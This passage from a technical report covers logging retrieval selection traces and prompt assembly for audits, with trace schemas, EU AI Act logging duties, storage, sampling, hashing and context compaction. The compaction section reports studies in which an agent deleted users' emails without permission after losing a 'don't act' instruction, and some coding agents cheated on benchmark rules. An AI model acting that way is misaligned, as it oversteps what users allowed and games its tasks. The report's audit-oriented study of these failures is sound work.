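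The format still doesn't properly cover the later steps. The April list of operations includes embedding, retrieval, text generation and tool use, but not reranking. There is no attribute for a passage's length, the token budget, the reason for leaving a passage out or the index version, so the standard attributes can't record that E needed 700 tokens when only 400 were free. The retailer can add its own attributes for all of this, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them.

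The convention may also change. Its status in April was "Development", and OpenTelemetry has since moved all its generative AI conventions to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on 21 August the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release. The old registry page, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, now labels the current attributes as moved, though it still describes a retrieved document by its identifier and score.

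OpenTelemetry renamed the attribute for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. It asks tools that produce version 1.36 or earlier not to switch by default, so two programs in the same company can use different names for the same attribute. An auditor who searches a year of logs for only the new name would miss some entries, so a selection trace should include the version of its format.

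### TruLens and PROV

Other schemas cover more of the pipeline. TruLens, an open-source tool for evaluating language-model applications, combines OpenTelemetry's attributes with its own. TruLens' *Semantic Conventions* defines separate spans for retrieval and reranking. The retrieval span records the query, the number of passages requested and the text of those returned, but no identifiers or scores. The reranking span records the name of the reranker, the number of results to keep, and the texts, scores and ranks of the passages before and after reranking.

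| Fact about the laptop request | OpenTelemetry retrieval span | TruLens retrieval and reranking spans |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's question | Opt-in | Yes |
| Passages B, A and C | Identifiers and one score each, opt-in | Full texts, with scores at reranking |
| Rejected passages D and E | Only in a span for an earlier stage | Yes, with scores at reranking |
| Rejected passage F | Only in a span for an earlier stage | Text only |
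| BM25 scores and cosines | Only with a separate span for each search | No |
| Reranker scores | No separate attribute | Yes |
| Lengths and token budget | No | No |
| Reason for leaving a passage out | No | No |
| Index version | No | No |

With the TruLens spans, an auditor can see that E scored 0.64 and C scored 0.63. If the final prompt is also available, the auditor can compare it with the spans and see that E dropped out after reranking, but would still have to guess why. The texts are also imperfect identifiers because they show the exact words the system handled but not which document or version the words came from, and the retailer's old and new policies may share whole paragraphs.

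A program can also capture data that the storage system doesn't make available. TruLens puts the messages to and from the model in events, which are timestamped records attached to a span. It creates these events only if the operator opts in to content capture, and its Snowflake storage option doesn't currently expose them. A retailer using this storage option could switch on every setting and still not find the final prompt there when a customer complains. The only reliable check is to run a test request and read back what the storage returns.

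PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) recommended as a standard in 2013, instead describes where data came from. It represents entities (such as a passage or a prompt), activities (such as a search), agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible) and the relations between them. For instance, an activity can use or generate an entity, and one entity can derive from another. In the laptop example, the packing step uses the five reranked passages and generates the final selection. The prompt derives from B, A and C. D and E are linked to the packing step but not to the prompt.

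Spans mainly show when operations happened and which operations contained others. The trace shows that the reranking came before the model call, but it doesn't prove that the prompt used the reranker's output. PROV can record this dependency directly. It can also represent the old and new returns policies as two entities, one a revision of the other, so that an auditor can find the policy that replaced C. PROV has no standard terms for scores, cutoffs or budgets, so the retailer would have to add them, just as with OpenTelemetry, and another company might use different terms. The two formats work well together because the program can record spans as it runs and produce the PROV description from them later.

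### What cloud platforms record

Many companies don't run their own retrieval, so they depend on what their platform records. Ansari examined the documentation of four platforms, using evidence mostly dated 22 May 2026. Amazon's Bedrock Knowledge Bases returns a source address with each retrieved document. Anthropic's platform attaches citations to the generated text, OpenAI's search tools tag results with their sources, and Google offers citations for its own retrieval engine and for answers based on Google Search and Maps.

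Ansari defines this kind of logging as a record of the documents retrieved, the content passed to the model and the citations the model produced. The definition leaves out scores and rejected candidates. A search service may well return scores, but the developer has to save them. Because the model writes the citations, a citation of A in the laptop answer would show that the model named A as a source, not that the packing step chose it.

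Ansari rates retrieval logging as "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already uses the necessary technology commercially. Ansari separately assesses how well the logs would resist someone who wanted to mislead an auditor, using twelve combinations of an adversary's role and capability. Retrieval logging is adequate against none of them, partly adequate against four and inadequate against two. The other six aren't relevant to it.

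The platforms' own logs also expire quickly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and keeps less for customers with its "Zero Data Retention" option. Google keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 90 days as standard and 60 days for certain advanced models. The platforms keep these logs for their own purposes, not as selection traces. If a policyholder disputed a claim after five months, all of these logs would have expired.

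Google can also log requests and responses for other companies' models in a database that the customer owns, but only if the customer uses a regional endpoint. If an engineer picks the global endpoint for convenience, an auditor won't have these logs to read later.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the most prominent law that requires AI systems to keep logs. Its logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Three provisions are relevant here.

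Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider to monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer to monitor it in use. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, in each case only "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a provider runs the retrieval on its own servers and gives deployers only the answers, the deployers may have almost no logs to keep.

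None of these provisions mentions retrieval, rejected candidates or token budgets, and none requires anyone to log retrieval scores. A regulator could reasonably argue that the passages shown to the model are relevant events in a high-risk system, since a provider can hardly identify the risk of outdated sources without knowing which sources the model received. The argument is weaker for scores, because a log of the final prompts would already reveal the outdated text. Scores help explain how that text got into the prompt, but the Act doesn't expressly require such an explanation.

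The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as searching a database of faces for a person filmed in a station. Article 12(3) requires the logs of these systems to include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

This is the closest the Act comes to describing a selection trace, but it falls well short of one. The minimum covers searches that produced a match, but not the similarity score, the cutoff or the people who scored just below it. If a photograph matched one person with a score of 0.81 and the next person scored 0.80, the log wouldn't have to show how close the decision was.

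Most of the systems in this report would fall outside these duties. A system is high-risk if it belongs to one of the areas in Annex III of the Act, or if it is one of certain regulated products that need a third-party assessment, or a safety component of one. The areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes. The list covers pricing for life and health insurance, but not the retailer's assistant or answering questions about burst water heaters. An assistant that retrieves passages from job applications to help choose whom to interview would normally be covered. So would one that helps judges research the facts and the law, which depends heavily on retrieval. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks.

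These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the areas in Annex III, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to high-risk systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

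The amendment left the logging provisions unchanged. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes Articles 11, 17, 25 and 27, but not 12, 19 or 26. However, it allows the European Commission to limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to AI in products where product-safety law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission could therefore lighten the requirements for log design and the provider's duty to keep logs, but not the deployer's duty, which falls under Article 26.

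The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Standards matter because Article 12 doesn't specify what a good log looks like. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which describes the logging capabilities an AI system needs and a model for the information in its logs. An international standard isn't binding in itself. Under the Act, companies can presume that they comply if they follow a European harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, so a company that wants to rely on ISO/IEC 24970 should check which edition is current and whether the EU has listed it.

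### How much space a trace takes

Companies often give storage as a reason for not keeping more than the law requires. In JSON, a common text format for data, one candidate's identifier, hash, ranks, scores, length and outcome take about 300 bytes, so the six candidates in the laptop request take 1,800. The question, versions and settings might add 2,000 more, for a total of roughly 4 kilobytes.

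Storing the full text makes the record about five times as large. A to E contain 2,100 tokens, or about 8,400 bytes at four characters per token. If the instructions and the question take 800 tokens, the final prompt has 2,000 tokens and needs another 8,000 bytes. This brings the record to about 20 kilobytes. With a million requests a day, six months of records would take about 0.7 terabytes without text and 3.7 terabytes with it.

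Larger searches need more storage. In Microsoft's example of three subqueries with fifty candidates each, the numbers for all 150 candidates would take 45 kilobytes and their text would take 300 kilobytes. Storing the query's embedding adds about 1.5 kilobytes if it has 384 numbers of four bytes each.

Most of the text is repeated, though, because thousands of customers receive the same returns policy. Only the questions, the conversations and passages about individual people differ each time. The retailer can store each version of a passage once, under its hash, and put only the hash in each record. A collection of 10,000 passages with 400 tokens each takes 16 megabytes, so storage is a poor reason not to keep the passages if the collection changes slowly.

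Sending the text through a company's monitoring system is harder. OpenTelemetry warns that prompts can exceed the size limits of such systems, and it allows tools to truncate them. For large volumes or sensitive data, it advises storing the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and recording only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry has not yet defined a common format for these references and lists this as future work, so each company has to invent its own, and an auditor needs to know how to follow it.

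### Sampling leaves gaps

Monitoring systems often keep only some traces. Engineers measuring average search speed don't need every request, so they may keep a random 10%. A sample like this is also enough for some audits. If the retailer's expired policy reached 40 customers, there is a 98.5% chance that the retailer kept at least one of those traces. But if a particular customer complains, there is a 90% chance that the retailer kept no trace of that customer's request.

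The gaps can be worse if different parts of the system sample separately. If the search service and the program that calls the model each independently keep a random 10% of their spans, both halves of the record survive for only 1% of requests. Most systems avoid this by deciding at the start of each request whether to keep its spans and passing that decision along.

A sampling decision made at the start also has a weakness, because the program doesn't yet know how the selection will turn out. For model calls, OpenTelemetry lists the operation, provider, model and server as the attributes that a sampler may need at that point. None of them could show that C had expired.

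Some systems wait until requests have finished, then keep the trace of every request that failed or was slow. Such a system would not flag the laptop request, because every step ran without an error. The retailer could add a rule that keeps every trace with an expired passage or a small margin. The log would then need to record which rule kept each trace, because an auditor who mistook these traces for a random sample would greatly overestimate how often the problem occurs.

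It's safer to exempt selection traces from sampling. OpenTelemetry's conventions describe a hook, which is custom code that the monitoring tool runs for each model call, whether or not it keeps the span. The hook receives the instructions, inputs and outputs, so it can save the final prompt every time. It doesn't receive the list of candidates as such, so the retailer would have to store that list itself when the selection finishes, with an identifier that links it to the prompt.

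### Text, identifiers or hashes

C is out of date, so the retailer will eventually edit or delete it. The contents of the trace then determine what an auditor can do.

| The trace contains | After the retailer edits C | After the retailer deletes C |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier | The auditor finds the new text and may take it for the old | The auditor knows only that a passage with this identifier existed |
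| An identifier and a hash | The auditor can detect the change but can't read the old text | The auditor can check a copy from elsewhere, such as a backup |
| The full text | The auditor can read the old text and compare it with the new | The auditor can still read the text, so a copy has survived the deletion |
| An identifier and a hash, with an archive of old versions | The auditor can read the old text and check it against the hash | The auditor can do the same until the archive deletes its copy |

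Recording only an identifier is the riskiest choice. Suppose the retailer corrects the return period in C from 14 days to 30 but keeps the same identifier. An auditor who looks up C a month later will see the right period and may conclude that the model misread it. With a hash, the auditor can tell that C has changed, but not by how much, because correcting a comma alters the hash as completely as correcting the return period.

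Storing the full text is the most convenient option, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who can edit the log can also change the text without being detected unless there is a safeguard such as a chain of hashes. The last option keeps the record small and the evidence readable. It is usually the best choice for ordinary documents such as policies and manuals, but it depends on somebody maintaining the archive for as long as the traces are kept.

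A hash can reveal the text it was made from, because anybody who has the hash can guess a text, hash the guess and compare. If a logged question has a fixed wording and contains an eight-digit account number, there are only 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can try them all within minutes. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random value to each text before hashing it and storing that value separately. If the retailer later deletes the random value, nobody can use the hash to test guesses, but the retailer can no longer use it to check a copy of the text either.

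### Keeping logs and deleting them

A selection trace can contain personal data in unexpected places, as well as in the user's question, which OpenTelemetry warns may be sensitive. An identifier can be just as revealing if it is a file name like "complaint-against-J-Smith". Rejected candidates are a larger problem, since a search for one customer's file may turn up passages from the files of ten others. The model never receives those passages, but logging their full text creates new copies, possibly with weaker access rules than the originals.

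Darapaneni and colleagues treat retrieved information as a separate state from collected information, with its own questions about legal basis and retention. Permission to keep a customer's file for seven years doesn't automatically cover every copy a search makes of it.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits such copies. Article 5 allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and to keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in many circumstances. The AI Act doesn't override these rules. Both of its storage duties apply unless data-protection law provides otherwise, and the amended Article 2(7) in the Future of Life Institute's text confirms that data-protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act.

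The two sets of rules conflict less than they appear to, because the right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. A provider of a high-risk system can therefore normally refuse a request to delete a required log after three months. But the legal-obligation exception covers only data needed to meet the obligation. The AI Act doesn't require scores or rejected passages, so a company that wants to keep personal data of this kind probably needs another justification. The retailer can't rely on the six-month minimum because its assistant isn't high-risk.

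Suppose the job-application assistant considers 40 applications and gives the model passages from five. Keeping a second copy of the other 35 applicants' text is hard to justify. Yet these applicants have the most to gain from the trace, because it may be the only evidence of why their applications never reached the model. If the employer deletes everything about them, nobody can check whether a faulty filter was responsible. Scores that relate to identifiable applicants are also personal data, so an applicant can generally ask for a copy of her own.

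A reasonable compromise is to keep different parts of the trace for different lengths of time. The employer could keep the identifiers, hashes, scores and reasons for exclusion for as long as an applicant can bring a claim, and leave the text in the recruitment system, where it already has access rules and a deletion date. It would replace names with random identifiers and keep the key separately. This reduces the risk but doesn't make the data anonymous, because the employer can still use the key to link the data back to applicants.

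If an applicant then has her application erased, the employer deletes the text and the key entry that links the random identifier to her. The remaining record might show that one application ranked sixth when the cutoff was five, with a margin of 0.02. An auditor could still use it to count close decisions or check the arithmetic, but could no longer read the application to judge whether it deserved a higher score. If a dispute has already begun, the employer should suspend deletion of the relevant traces, since the exception for legal claims may allow it to keep them and a court may require it to.

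## Whether the selected passage reached the model

The retailer's selection trace ends with a list of three passages, B, A and C. The model receives a single text, which several programs may process between the ranking and the model call. Any of them can drop or change a passage without changing the list.

### Between the list and the prompt

A search index usually returns identifiers, and another program then fetches the texts. If the retailer corrected C this morning but last rebuilt its index yesterday, the search ranks the old wording but the model receives the new one. Some systems search short passages but give the model the whole page around each one, so the log identifies only part of the text the model received.

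Some pipelines search twice. An agent might pick the current returns policy from a table of company documents and pass only its title, "Returns policy", to a search engine. If an older version with the same title ranks higher, the model would read that version even though the log correctly recorded the agent's choice.

Removing duplicates after selection carries a similar risk. A and B state the same return period, so a program might drop A as a repetition and lose A's exception for opened software, which B doesn't mention.

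Truncation can happen more than once. The packing program counts 1,200 tokens for B, A and C, which is within the budget of 1,300. But the model's own tokenizer may split the same text into 1,320 tokens. If a final safety check then removes everything beyond 1,300, C loses its last 20 tokens, which could be the sentence saying that a newer policy has replaced this one.

Compression shortens the passages. Some tools delete the words that seem to carry the least information, but deleting an "unless" can reverse a rule. Formatting can also change a passage's meaning. If a program flattens a table of return periods into plain text, "30 days" may end up next to the wrong product.

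Even the arrangement of an otherwise identical prompt can matter. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) compares three versions of a simple agent that differ in where the list of tools goes and whether the model's earlier reasoning stays in the history. It reports that such small variations measurably affect performance. The paper also proposes a notation that shows which kinds of text a context contains at each step, and in what order. A trace could refer to such a description, but the description documents the design and not the contents of any particular call.

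### Recording the final prompt

The retriever's log is evidence of what the retriever returned. To show what the model received, the program has to save the final prompt, or at least its hash, when sending it, and link that record to the passages.

Suppose the laptop prompt has 2,000 tokens. The instructions fill the first 700, B runs from 701 to 1,200, A from 1,201 to 1,600 and C from 1,601 to 1,900, and the customer's question comes last. With these positions, an auditor can cut C out of the prompt, hash it and compare the result with the hash of the stored passage. If the two match, C arrived complete. Recording positions in characters is safer, because token positions depend on the tokenizer.

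Formatting changes the hash even if it only removes a blank line, so a simple comparison would raise many false alarms. For each passage, the record therefore needs more than the identifier and hash of the stored text. It should also contain:

- the start and end positions in the final prompt
- the hash of the text as inserted
- the changes the program made on purpose, such as "removed blank lines" or "cut after 280 tokens"

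The hash of the whole prompt is still useful because it also covers the text between the passages. If somebody later claims that the instructions were different, the retailer can rebuild the prompt from the template, the archived passages and the question, and check that its hash matches the recorded one. A mismatch would show that the prompts differ but not where, and the separate passage hashes would help locate the difference.

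This record covers what the retailer sent, but the provider may shorten it before the model processes it. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's Assistants API has a mode that drops messages from the middle of a conversation to fit a token budget. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic's interface can summarise a conversation or clear old tool results on its own servers. The trace should record whether such options were on and anything the provider reports about what it removed.

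### How often a second search loses the choice

*Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (Vohra, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a pipeline fails to deliver a passage it has already chosen. The study used 600 questions from HybridQA, a dataset of questions about tables whose cells link to Wikipedia passages. It kept only questions whose answer was in one linked passage and not in the table.

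Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each read every question with its table and chose the link that seemed necessary for the answer. This gave 1,800 records, of which six had invalid outputs and two had links to passages missing from the collection. In another 329, the model chose a different passage from the one the dataset connects to the answer. The main test used the other 1,463 records, where the model's choice and the dataset gave the same expected passage.

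Vohra and colleagues then used nine methods to turn each choice into evidence. Two look up the passage directly, by its key or its exact title. The other seven use the title as a query to search all 286,270 passages and keep the top five results.

| Method | Chosen passage missing from the top five | Share of 1,463 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup by key | 0 | 0% |
| Lookup by exact title | 0 | 0% |
| Hybrid search with a reranker | 14 | 1.0% |
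| ColBERTv2 (compares texts token by token) | 20 | 1.4% |
| BGE-M3 (embedding search) | 65 | 4.4% |
| BM25 on titles only | 66 | 4.5% |
| Hybrid search without a reranker | 148 | 10.1% |
| BM25 on titles and bodies | 284 | 19.4% |
| BM25 on bodies only | 389 | 26.6% |

The losses are striking because the query was the passage's own title. BM25 on article bodies probably does badly because an article may name its subject only once, while articles on related subjects repeat the name.

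The hybrid search merges BM25, BGE-M3 and ColBERTv2 by reciprocal rank fusion, and it does worse than either BGE-M3 or ColBERTv2 alone. This is probably because rank fusion penalises a passage missing from one of the lists, so a weak third list can push out a passage ranked first in the other two.

Reranking the top 100 fused results repaired most of this, but 14 losses remained. "Philadelphia Athletics" ranked fifth after fusion and seventh after reranking, so the reranker removed it from the evidence. Six of the 14 losses were at rank seven or eight, and a slightly later cutoff would have kept them in the evidence. The other eight were outside the top 20.

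If the model must receive the chosen passage, the simplest remedy is to look it up by its key, put it in one of the five places, and fill the other four by searching. The exact percentages may not carry over to other systems, since the study used one English collection and each question appears up to three times, once per model. But any system that searches for a passage instead of looking it up by its identifier risks missing it.

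The 329 disagreements show why an audit must specify which passage it checks for. In one of them, Claude chose "Xavier University" and the dataset linked "Xavier Musketeers football". With the query "Xavier University", BM25 on bodies ranked the football team third and the university sixth, so a check for the dataset's passage would pass and a check for the model's choice would fail. BGE-M3 ranked the team 16th and the university first, which reverses both results. When Vohra and colleagues searched with the original question instead, the two checks disagreed on 106 of the 1,792 usable records. A benchmark's recall score normally measures whether the dataset's passage was retrieved, so it doesn't show whether the pipeline delivered the passage the model chose.

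### Failed, unverifiable and missing

Vohra and colleagues also published a format for such checks, the Returned-Object Profile. Before a run, the operator writes a declaration stating which part of the pipeline is under test and whether that part must deliver the chosen passage. The declaration also specifies which passage counts, which field holds the returned identifiers, how many of them to check and which records the run should contain.

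A versioned table, the resolver, maps different identifiers for the same object to one name. For an object stored in several pieces, the operator also chooses whether the returned list must contain at least one piece (the "any" rule) or every piece (the "all" rule). If the retailer had split its current policy into a page of definitions and a page of return periods, the "any" rule would pass a prompt that contained only the definitions.

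The evaluator gives each record one of seven verdicts, and the most useful distinction is between FAIL and UNVERIFIABLE. FAIL means that the list of returned identifiers is readable and the chosen passage isn't on it, so an engineer should look at the retrieval. UNVERIFIABLE means that the list is missing or malformed, so the problem is in the logging and nobody can tell whether the passage arrived. Counting both as failures would make logging faults look like retrieval faults, while ignoring unreadable records would let an operator improve the score by losing logs.

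The declared list of expected records guards against a related error. Suppose the retailer's assistant handled 10,000 requests in a day, 200 records vanished when a job crashed, and the other 9,800 all passed. The surviving records would have a 100% pass rate, but the Returned-Object Profile compares them with the list and reports the run as unverifiable. It would report the run as failed if any surviving record had failed. Duplicate or unexpected records make the run invalid.

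The evaluator checks only the identifiers it receives. If the operator gives it the retriever's output, truncation can later remove a passage that passed the check, so the list of passages in the final prompt is a better input. The evaluator also can't establish who produced the logs or whether the operator wrote the declaration before the run.

### What happened when the passage was missing

A lost passage would matter little if the model could answer without it. Vohra and colleagues first compared existing answers to the same question from two prompts. Each prompt had five passages, but only one prompt included the chosen passage. In three such comparisons, with 200 to 903 pairs each, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference was 28.6 to 31.0 percentage points higher with the passage. The two prompts also differed in their other passages, their order and their length, so the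 chosen passage may not account for the whole difference.

They then ran a cleaner test on 64 items, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered each version of a prompt three times. One version was intact, and another lacked only the chosen passage. For 59 of the items, a control version lacked a different passage of similar length that didn't contain the answer.

Removing the chosen passage lowered the share of exact answers by 77.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 68.8 to 85.4. Removing the control passage made no clear difference. If an item counts as correct when at least two of its three answers were right, the model got 63 of 64 items correct with the intact prompt, 57 of 59 without the control passage and 9 of 64 without the chosen passage. Some calls failed and counted as wrong answers, but the drop was at least 73.4 points under the least favourable treatment of these failures.

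The figure of 77.6 doesn't describe a typical question. Vohra and colleagues picked the 64 items because earlier answers had been right with the passage and wrong without it, in two separate comparisons. The new calls confirm that this pattern was real and that the passage caused it, but they don't show how common it is. Questions that the model can answer from its training or from another passage in the prompt had little chance of being picked.

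### Agents rebuild the context at every step

An agent calls the model again after each round of tool results, often dozens of times for one request. The calls are independent, so the program has to assemble a new context each time. A passage can be in the context at step 8, absent at step 12 and back at step 18. One list of passages for the whole request can't show this, so the trace needs an assembly record for every call.

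*ContextRender* (Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to split a dinner bill among roommates. At step 8 it looked up their contact details. It used two of the email addresses at steps 15 and 16, and at step 18 it needed the third, Nancy's. A rule that kept the most recent results had dropped the contact list by then. A rule that kept the results most similar to the current step had also dropped it, because the list contained nothing about payments.

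Their own system stores every tool result in full, with its position and time, and chooses again before each model call which results to include. A result's score rises when later steps reuse a distinctive value from it, such as a customer number. They replayed recorded runs of GPT-4.1 on tasks in simulated apps, with room for about 6,000 tokens of history, and counted how often a result was still in the context when the agent reused it. The rate was 64% when they selected by age, 71% by similarity, and 87% by age, similarity and reuse combined. For results more than 25 steps old, the rates were 19%, 47% and 69%.

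When the history grows too long, many agents replace it with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In selection, the program keeps some of the original items and drops the rest, so a trace can list what remains. In generation, a language model writes a summary, whose sentences may not appear in the original. The coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI write summaries, while Claude Code and OpenCode also clear or shorten old tool results.

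The full history often stays in storage, but the model no longer receives it. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarising an 800,000-token history in 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for every query. Agents therefore carry the existing summary forward, and the next compaction works from that summary. Anything the first summary omits is also missing from later ones unless the agent fetches it again.

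### Instructions lost in compaction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. In the reported counts, the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was gone and in 2 of the 25 where it survived. Losing the instruction clearly mattered, but the agent still deleted nothing in most of the sessions without it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

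In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations and research sessions. On average, only 17% survived. Neither keeping only the last five turns nor using a tool that deletes unimportant words preserved any. Results for GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the type of conversation. A much larger share survived in shorter histories, about 90% in some tests at 10,000 tokens.

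Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on long programming tasks. One benchmark told the agent to rebuild a program and prohibited copying the original, using the internet, or wrapping the original in new code. These three rules appeared once, at the start. An average of 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, even though the summary prompt asked for lasting constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

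For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting more often barely changed the benchmark scores. The agent could reread its code from disk, but the rules existed only in the context. An operator who watches only task scores would probably not notice the loss of the rules. Some agents in these tests cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

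Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% survived the next compaction. The figure was about 75% with a second judge model. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

The gap between 17% and 81% probably has several causes. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models, and the instructions they inserted were often unrelated to the surrounding text. But real instructions alone don't close the gap, because no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints they took from actual software issues. The choice of model and agent therefore seems to matter a good deal, and an operator should measure its own system before relying on either figure.

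A missing rule also doesn't prove that the model misbehaved. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports 90 tests with five models. Context assembly dropped or damaged safety rules in some of the tests, but the study found no unsafe action in any of the 90. A trace can establish that a rule was missing when the agent acted, but an auditor has to check the record of the agent's actions to determine whether it broke the rule.

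One remedy is to keep instructions out of the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instruction into a separate list and append this list after every compaction. More than 90% of instructions then survived in each of the three kinds of session. An auditor can also compare the list with the final prompt of every later call.

### Linking a summary to its sources

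Summaries also lose facts and their sources. *Facts as First Class Objects*, a 2026 paper on memory for language models, observes that compression discards exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that sources are lost when a summary merges many attributed statements into one without attribution.

Suppose the laptop customer keeps chatting and the assistant compacts the conversation into a summary that includes "Return period: 30 days, or 14 in some cases." The 30 days came from A and B, and the 14 came from the replaced policy in C. The assistant later tells the customer that 14 days apply. The final prompt for that answer contains none of the three passages, so an auditor who searches it for C would wrongly conclude that the old policy did not affect the answer.

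To make the connection visible, the trace needs the following for each compaction:

- the text of the summary and its hash
- the identifiers and hashes of all messages, passages and earlier summaries that it replaced
- the model that wrote it, the prompt it used and the call after which the summary took effect
- anything the program removed or carried over without summarising it

The last item covers steps that do not appear in any summary. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Claude Code replaces images with a marker before it summarises, then inserts a message marking the boundary between the old history and the summary. Mistral Vibe, another agent, puts earlier user messages back into the context next to the summary.

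The program should record these links itself and not leave them to the model that writes the summary. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether an item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were about as accurate as random guessing. The test is extreme, but it suggests that a summary is a poor place to keep a long list of identifiers.

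*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a system that works this way. It stores every message unchanged, and whenever a summary replaces some messages, the program attaches their identifiers to it. A summary of summaries points to the earlier ones, so an auditor can follow the chain back to the original words. The one gap concerns large files, for which the system stores only a location on disk. If somebody edits such a file, the link leads to text the model never received. A hash of the file would at least reveal the change.

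Other designs keep less. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes a program that saves identifiers, hashes and summaries but not the original text, which an auditor would have to find elsewhere. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) describes a system that lets the model decide which part of the history to summarise and archives the originals under their old labels. The trace should also record the model's decision, since no fixed threshold explains the timing of the summary.

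*ContextNest* (2026), a system for controlling what agents read, logs the address, version and time of every document access. This would identify the exact version of C, but an access record alone doesn't show how long the text stayed in the context afterwards. Links from summaries to sources are also limited, because they show which passages the summariser was given but not which one a particular sentence came from.

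### Inspecting the prompt before the call

All these records help after something has gone wrong. A program can also show how it plans to fill the context before it calls the model. Gong (2026), in *Structured Prompt Language*, borrows the idea from databases, where the command EXPLAIN displays how the database will carry out a query without running it. In Gong's language, the developer lists the sources of a prompt, sets a limit for each and a total budget, and can then ask for the plan. One example has a budget of 8,000 tokens:

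| Part of the plan | Tokens | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | 20 | 0.2% |
| Conversation history | 500 | 6.2% |
| Retrieved documents | 3,000 | 37.5% |
| Question | 200 | 2.5% |
| Reserved for the answer | 2,000 | 25.0% |
| Unused | 2,280 | 28.5% |

The output also shows the estimated cost, $0.0412, and whether each source comes from a cache. A developer can see that documents will take up six times as much space as the history, and can change the limits without paying for a call.

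If the sources don't fit, the planner shrinks the largest by up to half, then the next largest, until the total is small enough. The plan marks the sources that it shrank. Because no source shrinks by more than half, sources that total more than twice the available space still won't fit. The planner chooses what to shrink only by size, so it would cut a long safety policy before a short greeting.

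The plan allocates space to sources and doesn't list individual passages. The example requests five documents with a joint limit of 3,000 tokens. If each had 700 tokens, they would total 3,500, and the program would truncate them to fit when it ran the query. If it cut from the end, the fifth document would keep only 200 tokens, yet the plan would still show 3,000 tokens of documents. Gong's tests checked the planning and didn't call a model, so they don't show whether the plans lead to better answers.

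A plan is more useful if the program also stops when something essential doesn't fit. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 48 cases in which the safety rules competed for limited space. A program that only inserted the applicable rules continued with an incomplete set in 25 cases, without any warning. When it first checked that the complete set fitted, it stopped in those 25 cases. The retailer could do both by printing the plan again after assembly, with each passage's identifier, planned length and actual length, and holding back any call in which a required passage is shorter than planned.

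## Whether a recorded selection can be reproduced

Suppose the customer disputes the answer about the faulty laptop, and an auditor wants to check the record that the assistant selected B, A and C. The auditor can replay the selection, which means running it again to see whether it gives the same result. The replay can start from the logged scores and repeat only the choices, or start from the customer's question and repeat the whole search. Repeating only the choices takes little computation and should give an exact match. Repeating the search tests more of the record, but a mismatch is harder to interpret because a search system can give different results on different days without any tampering.

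### Recomputing the choice from logged scores

To recompute the selection, the auditor gives a program the five reranker scores, the passage lengths, the budget of 1,300 tokens, and the packing and tie-breaking rules. The program should again select B, A and C. This takes a fraction of a second and needs no index or model.

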